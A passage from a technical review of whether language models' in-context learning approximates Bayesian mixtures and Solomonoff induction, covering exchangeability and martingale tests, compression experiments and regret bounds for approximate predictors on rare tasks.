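Bayes' theorem requires α to be zero when examples are independent and equally informative. Bigelow and colleagues begin with this case, then add the exponent because earlier studies had found that log probabilities follow a power law in the number of examples. If α is one half, doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples.

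The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour across five personas. It also predicted how many examples it would take to make the persona more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. But the team tested the formula on held-out steering strengths, not on held-out numbers of examples. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the effects of steering and examples add in log odds than for the formula's rate of learning.

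The formula also conflicts with the mixture bound if we take its terms literally. It treats the probability of an answer in the persona's style as the posterior weight of the persona, which implies that the default persona never gives such an answer. A single example in that style would then rule out the default, but in the formula the evidence builds up slowly. Suppose the log odds start at −5 nats, so the persona has a prior weight of 0.0067, and γ is 1. A mixture with this prior weight could lose at most 5 nats more than a predictor that knew the persona. The formula's losses add up to about 17 nats if α is zero, and about 61 if α is one half.

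A mixture with a much smaller prior weight for the persona could lose that much, so these numbers don't rule out that Llama is a mixture. Slow accumulation of evidence is also consistent with Bayesian prediction. A hundred questions about narcissism overlap a great deal, and a good Bayesian predictor that accounted for the overlap would give the later ones less weight. The exponent α describes the slowdown well, but the theory didn't predict its value.

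### Predicting the output of random programs

Solomonoff induction should predict the outputs of short programs well, even if their patterns are unlike those in human text. In 2025, a theoretical computer scientist spent a week trying to refute the idea that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. The idea would look baseless if the models couldn't predict such outputs reasonably well.

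The test used 10,000 binary sequences, produced by running random programs with the sampling method of Grau-Moya and colleagues. GPT-2 models of several sizes read each sequence as comma-separated 0s and 1s. The experimenter kept only the probabilities of 0 and 1 and rescaled them to add up to one. In a quick check, writing the digits as English words didn't improve GPT-2's predictions.

The experimenter also trained a transformer on outputs from the same sampler. Training ran for 52,000 steps, compared with 500,000 in the original work, but the loss had nearly stopped improving by the end of the shorter run. The other baselines were Markov models fitted to another 10,000 outputs. These models predict each symbol from the few before it.

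The specially trained transformer had the lowest total loss by a small margin. All the GPT-2 models easily beat the Markov models, which hardly improved with longer context. Larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better than smaller ones, although they seemed to have a slight advantage on long sequences. The experimenter suggested that larger models might take longer to identify the type of sequence, and concluded that language models do reasonably well at this task without special training, but that it is unclear whether they approximate Solomonoff induction or do something else that happens to work.

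The experiment tests how well models predict more than how quickly they improve with context. It recorded loss at each position, but most of the sequences were short, so the losses at later positions are averages over a small and unusual set of outputs. The specially trained transformer predicted badly at those positions, but this had little effect on its total loss. The experiment also had no exact predictor to compare the models with. The programs' lengths gave only a very loose upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff induction.

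The Markov baselines may also have been too easy to beat. If their probabilities came from thousands of unrelated programs and then stayed fixed, they couldn't adapt to each new sequence. Many random programs print simple repetitive outputs, which GPT-2 can predict by copying from earlier in the sequence. Context tree weighting, started afresh on each sequence, would have been a stronger baseline.

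One reader of the results argued that almost any search through a sufficiently expressive set of patterns would do well on this task. If a network represents patterns as inputs to a flexible internal computation, far more of the possible inputs produce simple patterns, because simple patterns need fewer specific settings. Even a network that guessed inputs at random until one matched the data would favour simple patterns, much as Solomonoff induction does. On this view, the result shows that the network's internal "language" is expressive but gives little evidence about how the network searches.

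This is a good objection to reading the experiment as evidence for a special mechanism, but less of an objection to the mixture account. Choosing hypotheses at random according to a prior, and keeping only those that fit the data, is a way of sampling from the posterior. Averaged over many such guesses, the forecasts are exactly those of the mixture. The disagreement is then about the prior, and whether the network's internal language resembles a universal machine closely enough for the comparison with Solomonoff to be informative. One could investigate this by checking whether GPT-2's total loss on a sequence rises in step with the length of the shortest known program for it.

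### Compressing images and sound

*Language Modeling Is Compression* used data even further from ordinary text. The team cut greyscale images and recordings of speech into pieces of 2,048 bytes and compressed them by arithmetic coding, with the probabilities supplied by a language model. The largest model was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights and trained mainly on text. It compressed the image patches to 48.0 per cent of their original size, compared with 61.7 per cent for PNG, a format designed for images. It compressed the speech to 21.0 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for FLAC, a format designed for sound. (The paper's abstract gives 43.4 and 16.4 per cent for Chinchilla, but its detailed results have the higher figures, which the later review repeats.)

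Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia roughly doubled the size of the images, because they gave very low probabilities to the bytes that occurred. Chinchilla must therefore have relied on some more general ability, with only 2,048 bytes in which to adapt. It could still have learned something quite simple from those bytes. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so a model can save many bits just by predicting a value close to the last one.

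The result reverses if the compressed file has to include the model. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, about 140 times the size of each one-gigabyte dataset. Chinchilla saves 0.137 gigabytes more than PNG on each gigabyte of image patches, so it would have to compress about a terabyte of them to make up for its size.

For in-context learning, the relevant figures are those that exclude the model's size, since the question is how well a trained model adapts to new data. The model's size matters for claims about simplicity, because Solomonoff induction favours short descriptions and including 140 gigabytes of weights makes a description long.

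The comparison with PNG and FLAC tests only whether the model predicts well. The team also measured compression for sequences of different lengths, using a smaller Chinchilla model with one billion weights. Most of the rates improved quickly as the sequences got longer, which the team attributes to learning from context. But a compression rate is an average over the whole sequence, so it can keep improving after learning has stopped. If a model's loss is 8 bits on each of the first 100 bytes and 4 bits on each later byte, its average is 6 bits per byte at length 200 and 4.2 at length 2,000. The loss at each position would show the rate of learning more clearly, but the entropy of the images and speech would still be unknown.

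*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes later work by Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues that dealt with the problem of size. Networks with up to 20 million weights beat the standard compressors on a gigabyte of data even when the compressed size included the weights, but only on kinds of data they had trained on. Networks trained on text and images compressed new images well, but not sound. The review concludes that the ability to compress unfamiliar kinds of data must appear somewhere between 20 million and roughly a billion weights, though it may also depend on the size and variety of the training data.

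## Are language models' predictions consistent with Bayesian updating?

A Bayesian mixture must satisfy certain identities whatever its prior, so researchers can check whether a language model updates like one without knowing the model's prior or the lowest achievable loss. They have mostly used data whose order carries no information, such as coin flips, and several language models fail the checks. These models don't treat such data as an ideal statistician would, but a perfect mixture over web documents might also fail some of the checks.

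### Exchangeable sequences

A sequence is exchangeable if its probability doesn't depend on the order of its items. For example, one predictor gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips. It gives HHTH a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 × 3/5 = 0.05, and THHH a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 0.05.

Any mixture of sources that each draw their items independently is exchangeable, because reordering a sequence doesn't change its probability under any of the sources. De Finetti's theorem is the converse, that every exchangeable sequence is such a mixture, but it holds only for infinite sequences. For example, drawing both balls from an urn with one red and one blue gives an exchangeable sequence, but any mixture of independent draws would give some probability to two reds or two blues.

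Exchangeability also restricts how forecasts change. Given the data so far, the next two items are as likely to be a then b as b then a:

P(a, b) = P(b, a).

Summing both sides over every b gives the probability that the next item is a on the left and the probability that the item after it is a on the right, so these probabilities are equal. The second probability is also the average of the probabilities the model would give a after adding one item sampled from its own forecast. Adding such an item therefore leaves the forecast unchanged on average, which is the martingale property.

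For example, after 3 heads in 4 flips, the predictor above gives heads a probability of 4/6, or 0.667. Another head would raise this to 5/7, and a tail would lower it to 4/7. If the predictor samples the next flip itself, it adds a head two thirds of the time, so its average forecast of heads for the flip after that is still 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 0.667. Suppose another predictor also starts at 0.667, but gives heads 0.8 after a head and 0.5 after a tail. Its average forecast rises to 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.70 because of a flip that it generated itself.

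This second predictor obeys the laws of probability, and it is Bayesian in the loose sense that applies to every language model. But before either flip is observed, it assigns a higher probability to heads on the sixth flip than on the fifth, which no mixture of coins can do.

A predictor can have the martingale property without being an exchangeable mixture. The filter that Gupta and colleagues fitted to language models discounts its old counts before adding each coin flip. Whatever the discount, its forecast doesn't drift on average, but the forecast depends on the order of the flips, which can't happen in an exchangeable mixture.

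### Three checks on language models

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their prompts described the data as independent and identically distributed and then listed the observations, between 20 and 100 in most tests. The models continued each list by sampling one item at a time, usually 200 times over. The data were of three kinds:

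- coin flips, with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 for a 1
- draws from a bell curve with a mean of −1, 0 or 1 and a variance of 1
- patient records, in which 70 per cent of patients with a fever had a disease and 30 per cent of the others did

The team calculated three statistics from the continuations.

| Statistic | How it is calculated | Value for an exchangeable Bayesian predictor |
|---|---|---|
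| Drift | average of a continuation's first half minus that of its second half | zero on average |
| Correlation | how much more closely an item is related to the next one than to a later one | zero on average |
| Spread | how much the estimated mean varies between continuations | falls as 1/√n after n observations |

The correlation check can detect that a predictor isn't exchangeable even after its average forecast has stopped drifting. For example, the average forecast of the predictor that switches between 0.8 and 0.5 eventually settles at 0.714. But after any head, the probability of heads is 0.8 on the next flip and 0.74 on the one after that, whereas an exchangeable predictor would give both flips the same probability.

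The spread in the share of heads across continuations measures how uncertain the model still is about the source. After few flips, continuations should have quite different shares of heads, and four times as many flips should halve the spread. The discounting filter fails this test because its predictions effectively depend on only the latest few flips.

The team simulated an exact Bayesian predictor to find the range of drift and correlation that chance would produce. On coin flips, most models stayed within this range when the continuation was half as long as the list, although GPT-4 often didn't. Models left it more often when the continuation was twice as long. When it was ten times as long, the open models drifted steadily towards 1.

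Long continuations are a harsh test because even a small chance of going astray at each item adds up. If that chance is 1 per cent, a model will go astray at least once in 63 per cent of 100-item continuations. Falck, Wang and Holmes therefore gave more weight to short continuations and removed outliers.

The bell curve was harder for the models, partly because each number takes several tokens. With a mean of −1 and 100 observations, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the martingale property within 50 further draws. GPT-3.5's draws had a variance of only 0.71, but a Bayesian predictor's variance would have to exceed 1, because uncertainty about the mean adds to the stated variance of 1. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on the patient records.

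The team measured the spread for a fair coin. It shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, while Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to that rate. An unusual prior can't easily explain GPT-3.5's result. A strong prior near the coin's true bias could explain why the spread was too small after a few flips, but it would also have kept the spread small after many flips, when it was too large.

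These failures matter when people use a model to fill in missing data. Suppose a drug company has results from 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and samples the rest from a language model. Drift in the model's predictions would then change the drug's estimated benefit without any new patient data. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (Madden, 2025) extends this warning to simulated survey respondents and advises against generating new respondents in a prompt that contains earlier ones.

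### Is the average over orderings Bayesian?

Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues (2025) attribute violations of Bayesian updating to position encoding, the information about position that transformers add to each token. In *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, they claim to prove that these violations shrink as (log n)/n, and that transformers are nearly optimal when averaged over all orderings of the data.

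One of the argument's several problems is that it equates the martingale property with ignoring the order of past observations, when neither implies the other. The discounting filter has the martingale property but depends on order. A predictor that gives heads a probability of 0.5 after an even number of flips and 0.6 after an odd number ignores order, but it lacks the martingale property because its forecast changes predictably after each flip.

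The central equation is also doubtful. It sets the average complexity of the data given their ordering equal to their complexity without it, plus the information that data and ordering share. But knowing the ordering can't lengthen the shortest program that produces the data by more than a constant, because the program doesn't have to use it. The equation can therefore hold only if the shared information is negligible and so explains nothing.

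The claimed compression bound is also weak. It allows an excess loss that grows as √(n log n), while an exact predictor's excess loss for a coin grows as ½ log n. Ignoring constants, the bound allows about 365 bits of excess loss after 10,000 flips, compared with about 7 bits for the exact predictor.

The measurements don't support the claim either. Chlon and colleagues gave a GPT-3 model balanced sequences of 0s and 1s and recorded how much the log probability of a symbol changed when the model saw one more preceding symbol. An exact Bayesian predictor's forecast also changes with each symbol, by about 0.01 nats at position 100. The curve they fitted to GPT-3 gives about 0.004 there, so the change they call a violation is smaller than the one correct updating would cause.

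Averaging over orderings also does not remove the drift that Falck, Wang and Holmes found. They shuffled the observations before generating each continuation, so their drift and correlation figures are already averages over orderings.

Position encoding may still contribute to order effects, but a language model with several layers could depend on order without it, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Position encoding also doesn't necessarily cause large errors. The transformers that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained used it and still matched context tree weighting at the lengths they were trained on.

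A later version of the paper is more careful. It presents position encoding as one possible source of order effects and gives an upper limit on their size in a simplified model. Its main result about averaging is an exact identity:

average extra loss of single orderings = extra loss of the averaged forecast + a term that is never negative.

Suppose the correct forecast is 0.7, and a model gives 0.6 or 0.8 depending on the order of the examples. Its extra loss averages 0.025 nats, and averaging the two forecasts removes all of it. If the correct forecast were instead 0.5, the averaged forecast of 0.7 would still have an extra loss of 0.087 nats. The identity holds for every predictor, so it doesn't prove that language models are Bayesian on average.

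If the order of the data is irrelevant, part of a model's approximation gap can be measured by averaging its predictions over different orderings. The resulting reduction in loss is a lower bound on the gap between the model and the exact predictor, and finding it doesn't require computing the exact predictor. Chlon and colleagues tested this on questions accompanied by passages of evidence. Averaging over orderings of the passages reduced the loss by 0.104 nats per token in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but by only 0.010 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

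They also compared a Qwen model with an exact predictor, using lists of number pairs that followed a noisy straight line. After 100 pairs, the average value forecast by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a correlation of 0.99 with the exact predictor's. Its full forecast still lost 0.131 bits more than the exact predictor's, down from 0.388 bits more after 25 pairs. By the k/(2n) rule, an exact predictor would lose only about 0.014 bits by not knowing the line's two parameters. A Qwen model twice as large came no closer to the exact predictor, with a gap of 0.160 bits.

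### How much does the order of examples matter?

In 2021, Lu and colleagues found that reordering the examples in a few-shot prompt could reduce a model's accuracy from nearly the best known to the level of random guessing, as *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* reports. Chlon and colleagues measured smaller effects, on average, in later models. On multiple-choice questions made from school mathematics problems, averaging forecasts over eight random orderings of the examples lowered the log loss by 3 per cent compared with a single ordering, while accuracy stayed near 43 per cent. On 1,200 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, averaging lowered the log loss by 0.3 per cent and raised accuracy from 69.8 to 70.1 per cent.

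These figures are compatible with the older result, because Lu and colleagues compared good orderings with bad ones. Average accuracy can also stay stable while individual answers change in both directions. The newer results show that order affects the probabilities even when it leaves average accuracy almost unchanged, so accuracy is a poor test of whether a model is updating correctly.

### Can imperfect training explain the failures?

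In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein and colleagues attribute the violations to the approximation gap. Two of Falck, Wang and Holmes's results fit this explanation. Fine-tuning a small GPT-3 model on 10,000 sequences of coin flips brought it closer to having the martingale property, though the fine-tuned models still failed some checks. The two instruction-tuned models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, generally did worst. Instruction tuning trains a model for a different goal from predicting web text, so it could move the model away from the mixture.

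But Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B had no instruction tuning and also failed some checks. Unless someone specifies how large a gap to expect, any failure is consistent with the explanation. A separate question is whether the mixture's guarantees still hold with a gap of a given size.

### Would a perfect mixture pass?

The order of items matters in most documents, so an ideal predictor of documents shouldn't be exchangeable in general. Suppose training sequences come equally often from a fair coin and from a source that starts at random and then repeats the previous symbol 90 per cent of the time. An exact Bayesian predictor gives heads a probability of 0.50 after HTHT and 0.34 after HHTT, which has the same counts but makes the repeating source more plausible. If the predictor then samples a flip from its own forecast and appends it to HHTT, its probability of heads on the following flip rises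 to 0.37 on average. Its forecasts therefore depend on order and lack the martingale property, even though it is exactly Bayesian.

Madden is therefore wrong to define a Bayesian model as one whose forecasts are coherent and also either exchangeable or free of drift. Falck, Wang and Holmes limit their claim to exchangeable data. They also note that the mixture of hidden Markov models studied by Xie and colleagues isn't exchangeable, although under that paper's further assumptions it behaves much like an exchangeable one.

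How well this explains the models' apparent departures from Bayesian updating depends on the prompt. Falck, Wang and Holmes told the models that the observations were independent, which should have shifted nearly all the posterior weight to sources that ignore order. A model might still give such a statement little weight if, in its training data, the lists that followed similar statements weren't random. People who make up coin flips, for example, may avoid long runs. The tests can't distinguish a mixture that learned this from a model that uses the instruction badly. The variance of GPT-3.5's draws is harder to reconcile with Bayesian updating, because the prompt stated the correct variance and the 100 observations reflected it.

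### Drift in repeated answers

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for drift in ordinary question answering. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, keeping its earlier answers in the context. They read its forecasts directly from the probabilities it assigned to the options, rather than estimating them from samples. The average forecast drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off.

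They acknowledge that levelling off is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. The predictor that settles at an average of 0.714 levels off but still jumps between 0.8 and 0.5. They therefore also measured drift from particular histories of answers, and found two ways to reduce it in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. One was to start the list with "seed" answers that the model had given independently to the ordinary question. The other was to fine-tune the model so that its forecasts for early answers matched its forecasts for later ones. Fine-tuning reduced drift more than seeding, and combining the two reduced it most.

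Kim and colleagues' accuracy results count against their description of the stable forecast as the model's true belief. On a test of common sense, Llama-3.1-8B got 78 per cent right when asked once, but 50 per cent when they used the frequencies of its repeated answers without seeds. With five seeds, accuracy returned to 78 per cent, which is unsurprising because the seeds came from the model's ordinary answers. Reducing drift didn't always make the probabilities more reliable either. On the same test, repeated answers with five seeds had a calibration error (the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy) of 0.197, compared with 0.107 for asking once. Fine-tuning lowered it to 0.067.

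This experiment is only indirectly relevant to in-context learning, because the model's own answers contain no new evidence about the question. A model that ignored those answers would show no drift, even though it had learned nothing from its context.

### Which Bayesian claim fails

These results refute the claim that the tested models respond to a list of independent observations as an exchangeable Bayesian mixture would. The claim would have to be true for Ye and colleagues' equivalence between in-context learning and de Finetti's theory to describe such models, or for a model's continuations to count as samples from a posterior. It is closest to true for coin flips and short continuations, where most models passed the checks for drift and correlation.

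The broader claim that language models approximate the mixture behind their training data is still tenable, but anyone making it has to say how close the approximation is. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the order of the evidence alone accounts for a gap of at least 0.104 nats per token on one task. Any systematic error that remains after averaging adds to this gap.

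## Do the guarantees hold for an approximate Bayesian predictor?

No trained network matches the Bayesian mixture exactly, so the mixture bound does not strictly apply to any. Li and Teng worked out how much the bound weakens when a model only approximates the mixture. It weakens only slightly for sources that make up a large share of the training data. But for rare sources, the penalty for approximation can be hundreds of times larger than the bound itself, even if the model's average loss is almost perfect.

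### The cost of approximation

Let η be the approximation gap in bits, meaning the model's expected log loss on a whole training sequence minus the mixture's. For a source with prior weight w, Li and Teng prove that

expected regret against the source ≤ 1.58 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

The constant is e/(e − 1). The sum of the squared forecast errors over all symbols and steps has a bound of the same form, with a constant of 1.10. If η is zero, only the mixture bound remains, apart from the constant.

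The term η/w appears because η is an average. A source that supplies a share w of the training sequences adds w times its excess loss to the average, so an excess of η/w on that source raises the average by η. The constant is needed because a model may do slightly better than the mixture on other sources, which lets its excess on this one be larger than η/w.

The table shows both terms for a gap of 0.01 bits.

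| Source's share of the training data | Mixture bound, log₂(1/w) | Approximation term, η/w |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 2⁻²⁰, about 1 in a million | 20 | about 10,500 |

In the last row, η would have to be below 0.00002 bits for the approximation term to be smaller than the mixture bound.

Even 0.01 bits over a whole sequence is a very small gap. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* reports that small networks came about this close to the exact predictor on coins with switching biases. On the hidden-table source in *Learning Source Structure*, the best eight-layer transformers were still about 0.002 bits per token behind after 1,024 tokens. A gap of that size at each of those tokens would total about 2 bits. Once η exceeds about 0.53 bits, the approximation term is larger than the mixture bound for every source,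 even the most common.

Nobody knows η for a language model. Suppose it is 0.01 bits per token, or 10 bits for a document of 1,000 tokens. For a source that supplies a tenth of the training data, the theorem then limits regret to about 0.16 bits per token, which is a useful bound. For a source that supplies a thousandth, the limit is about 16 bits per token, which even guessing uniformly among 50,257 tokens would meet.

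Unlike the mixture bound, this bound can grow with sequence length. If a model has a constant gap per token, η grows in proportion to the length, and nothing guarantees that the model's forecasts converge to the source's.

### Spoiling the forecasts after a rare opening

Li and Teng prove that no better analysis can remove the term η/w, by constructing a model that does this badly. Here is a simple case. Suppose training uses 2²⁰ sources equally often, and each produces its own string of 20 bits followed by zeros forever. The mixture gives each of the first 20 bits a probability of one half, which costs it 20 bits, and then predicts the zeros with certainty. We can spoil this predictor for one source as follows:

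1. Pick a source. It always begins with its own 20 bits, but the mixture gives that opening a probability of only 2⁻²⁰.
2. Keep all the mixture's forecasts except those that come after this opening.
3. Replace the next 10,485 forecasts after the opening with equal probabilities for 0 and 1, so that each one loses one bit.

Only about one training sequence in a million begins this way, so the average loss rises by 10,485 × 2⁻²⁰, or just under 0.01 bits. But on the chosen source, the total loss rises from 20 bits to 10,505, because the model keeps guessing at random through thousands of zeros even though the opening has already identified the source with certainty.

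The construction works for any source that always produces the same sequence, if the mixture gives some opening of that sequence a probability not much greater than w. Li and Teng show that Solomonoff's mixture contains infinitely many such sources. If the shortest program for one of them has K bits, the penalty is of order η2ᴷ, so each extra bit doubles it. With η = 0.01 and a 50-bit program, the penalty is about 11 trillion, ignoring constants, whereas the mixture bound is about 50 bits.

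This is a serious problem for the view that language models learn quickly because they approximate Solomonoff induction. A model could be extremely close to Solomonoff's mixture on average and still fail to learn the output of a fairly short program. The choice of universal machine also matters more for an approximate predictor, because a c-bit interpreter can multiply η by 4ᶜ as well as add about c bits to the bound. Even a 10-bit interpreter can multiply η by about a million.

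However, the theorem is about the worst possible model, which differs for each source. It does not show that training produces such models. The paper is a theoretical preprint with no experiments on language models. Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, which they checked and revised.

### Good on average but bad on one task

The average case is much better. If we pick a source at random, with the same probabilities as in training, the model's expected total squared error is at most (ln 2)η greater than the mixture's. For η = 0.01 that is 0.007. For log loss, the average excess is at most η.

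As in Wakayama and Suzuki's analysis, the model's average squared error is exactly the mixture's error plus the squared distance between the two forecasts. The sum of these squared distances over all contexts is exactly the average squared error added by using the model instead of the mixture, and it is at most (ln 2)η.

Both results hold for the spoiled predictor. It loses an extra 10,485 bits on one source and nothing on the other 1,048,575, so its average excess is still below 0.01 bits. A model's whole gap can come from any single source, but not from all of them at once. Averaging the single-source bound therefore gives a far weaker bound than the average-case theorem. The average of η/w, weighted by w, is η times the number of sources, which is about 10,500 here and infinite for an infinite list.

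The average-case result also limits how many sources a model can handle badly. With η = 0.01, at most 0.7 per cent of the training data can come from sources on which the squared differences between the model's forecasts and the mixture's add up to more than 1.

Li and Teng suggest this contrast helps explain why language models get high average scores on benchmarks but fail on some rare tasks. But the average-case theorem doesn't directly cover benchmarks, because benchmark designers don't choose tasks in proportion to their frequency on the web.

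### When the test tasks differ from the training tasks

A further theorem covers test distributions that differ from the training distribution, provided that no source is more than C times as common in the test as in training. Compared with an ideal mixture for the test distribution, the model's average excess squared error is at most

(ln 2) × (√log₂C + √(Cη))².

The log C term is the extra loss from having the wrong prior, which even an exact mixture would incur. The Cη term is the approximation gap, magnified by the change in frequencies. If C is 1, the formula gives the average-case result. If the test uses a single source, C is 1/w and the formula has the same order as the single-source bound.

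C can be very large for the prompts people give language models. If few-shot prompts make up one in a million training documents but one in ten of the texts that users submit, C is at least 100,000. Even a gap of η = 0.01 bits then makes Cη at least 1,000 bits.

For tests on a family of related tasks, the limit depends on the family's total share of the training data. If a thousand tasks each make up one millionth of the data, together they make up one thousandth, so C is 1,000. With η = 0.01, the limit on their average excess is about 28. The excess on any one of these tasks may still be much larger.

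Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove a different kind of guarantee for transformers trained on tasks of several difficulty levels and tested on one. These transformers learn at the best possible rate for that level on every test distribution within a fixed chi-squared divergence (a measure of how far two distributions differ) of the training distribution at that level.

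### Adding data on rare tasks

Li and Teng's theorem gives a reason to add training data on tasks that are rare but important. If new data make up a share λ of the training mix, the limit for those tasks is of order log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare they were before. Raising a family of tasks' share from one in a million to one in a hundred reduces this sum from about 10,500 to 7.6. For the original data, which now make up 99 per cent of the mix, the sum is below 0.03. The same calculation applies to fine-tuning on a new task while repeating some of the old data, a common way to preserve a model's performance on earlier tasks.

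These figures assume that the new model approximates the new mixture as closely as the old model approximated the old one, which may be harder if the added tasks are difficult. Azizian and Hasan (2025) find a related trade-off in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* Training distributions that give more weight to extreme tasks help a model identify the right task when the test distribution shifts, but make it generalise worse when training data are limited.

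Two changes to the training objective, neither used in ordinary pretraining, could also protect rare tasks. If the training data have category labels, developers could minimise the excess loss of the worst category instead of the overall average. Li and Teng show that the bound for each category then depends on the gap within that category, not on how rare the category is. The labels are needed only during training. Developers could instead minimise the average of the squared log loss, which penalises very large losses more heavily. The approximation term then grows with the square root of 1/w instead of with 1/w, but the bound also gains a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

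### Finite training data and longer sequences

So far η has been a given number. Li and Teng also ask how large it is likely to be for a model trained on m sequences. The gap depends on limited capacity, imperfect optimisation and chance, because the training sequences may be unrepresentative. The probability that chance adds more than any fixed amount to the gap falls exponentially as m grows.

Even so, the expected gap can be infinite for every m. Suppose the data are single flips of a fair coin, and training chooses between two predictors, one that gives heads a probability of one quarter and one that gives it zero. If all m training flips are tails, training chooses the second predictor, whose loss is infinite if the next flip is heads. With 20 training flips, the chance of getting all tails is only about one in a million, but any chance above zero makes the average infinite. Squared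 error avoids this problem because it can't exceed 2 per step. Li and Teng therefore use it to extend the average-case guarantee to finite data, with an extra term that falls exponentially with m.

In their proof, the speed of this fall depends on the square of the probability of the least likely training sequence. For sequences of only 20 fair coin flips, that square is about one in a trillion, so the proof gives no useful limit until a model has trained on trillions of sequences. A sharper proof might do better, but this one cannot explain why a language model generalises from the text it has seen.

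The finite-data result also assumes that test sequences are as long as the training sequences. Small transformers are known to fail badly on longer sequences, which Li and Teng leave as an open question. They suggest continuing to train the model as new data arrive, but that would change the weights, so it would no longer be in-context learning.

### How rarity affects real models

The mixture account holds reasonably well for common tasks, because a low average loss guarantees that the model does nearly as well as the mixture on them. It guarantees very little about rare tasks, so something else must explain why a model does well on those. The most plausible explanation is that tasks share parts of the network. For example, an induction head copies a repeated name in any kind of document, so rare documents benefit from what the network learned on common ones. It would also be odd for a network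 to learn to treat one opening differently from a million others, as the spoiled predictor does. This explanation relies on assumptions about networks and training and does not follow from the regret bound.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) measured how performance depends on rarity using shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. All 25 shifts are equally complicated, but shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common. GPT-4 decoded at least 50 per cent of messages correctly for those three and fewer than 3 per cent for every other shift. This is a large effect of rarity at equal complexity, but the result comes from one 2023 model and concerns accuracy, whereas the theorems limit errors in the forecasts.

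Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, directly controlled how rare a task was in the training data. They trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, and inserted examples of two invented tasks. One was comparing two items by their position in an arbitrary order, and the other was a form of modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock). The frequency of the examples ranged from about 1,000 per training batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller models did, and also did better on unseen examples.

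Huang and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of several regression tasks. A network that can hold only a limited number of features keeps those that reduce the overall loss most, and a feature's value is its importance to a task multiplied by the task's frequency. The trained network therefore tends to make its errors on rare tasks, where they raise the average loss least. In small networks, updates for common tasks also erase what the network has just learned about a rare one. When the team inserted 100 examples of a rare task every 100 batches instead of one in each batch, the models learned the task less well, although the total number was the same.

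This supports the idea that a low average loss can hide failures on rare tasks, and it suggests that larger models have fewer such failures. However, these models learned the invented tasks in their weights, so the experiment doesn't show how rarity affects learning from context.

Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, come closest to measuring the gap in Li and Teng's theorems. They trained transformers to predict a label for a new row of a table from labelled rows in the context. The labels came from small random networks, so the team could estimate the exact Bayesian forecast by lengthy sampling. The gap was small on average but very uneven. With 1,024 or more rows in the context, a tenth of the inputs accounted for over 80 per cent of it. When the team multiplied the input values by 1.5, 2 or 3, which made them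 unusual for the training distribution, the gap grew with the multiplier for every context of 64 rows or more.

The errors were less concentrated on a few tasks. The worst tenth of tasks accounted for at most a third of the gap, far from the worst case, in which a single task would account for all of it. But every task in this experiment came from the same family, so none was rare in the way that an obscure cipher is rare on the web.

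Hülskamp and colleagues also find a lower limit on the gap without needing an exact predictor. They average the forecasts of several networks trained independently on data from the same distribution, and measure how much this lowers the loss. Chlon and colleagues used the same reasoning when they averaged over orderings of the evidence. The method could be applied to language models, separately for common and rare kinds of text, but it would miss any error that all the networks share.

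## Do examples select a known task or teach a new one?

A Bayesian mixture learns only by changing the weights of the sources it contains. If a prompt comes from some other source, the mixture usually shifts its weight to the source that predicts the prompt best, and it may keep incurring a small extra loss on every symbol. Whether language models only select tasks they already know therefore depends on which tasks pretraining has put into the mixture.

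### When the true source is missing

Suppose a source S generates the sequence and the mixture doesn't contain S. Pick any member T, with prior weight w. By the mixture bound, the mixture's total loss exceeds T's by at most log(1/w). T's expected loss exceeds S's by the KL divergence between their forecasts, summed over all steps. Adding the two gives

expected excess loss over S ≤ log(1/w) + total KL divergence between S and T.

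This holds for every member T, so the one with the smallest sum gives the tightest limit.

For example, suppose the mixture of coins with biases 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 predicts a coin with a bias of 0.7. The 0.8 coin is the closest, with a KL divergence of 0.041 bits per flip, compared with 0.119 for the 0.5 coin and 0.841 for the 0.2 coin. The mixture's weight concentrates on the 0.8 coin, and its expected excess loss keeps growing by about 0.04 bits per flip. Over 1,000 flips, that loss is at most 1.58 + 40.6, or about 42 bits.

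The mixture settles on the 0.8 coin slowly, because each flip adds an average of only 0.08 bits of evidence for it over the 0.5 coin. Until then, averaging the coins can make the forecast more accurate. After the sequence 11011101, the mixture's forecast was 0.717, closer to the true probability of 0.7 than any of its three coins. With more flips, the forecast eventually moves away from 0.7 towards 0.8.

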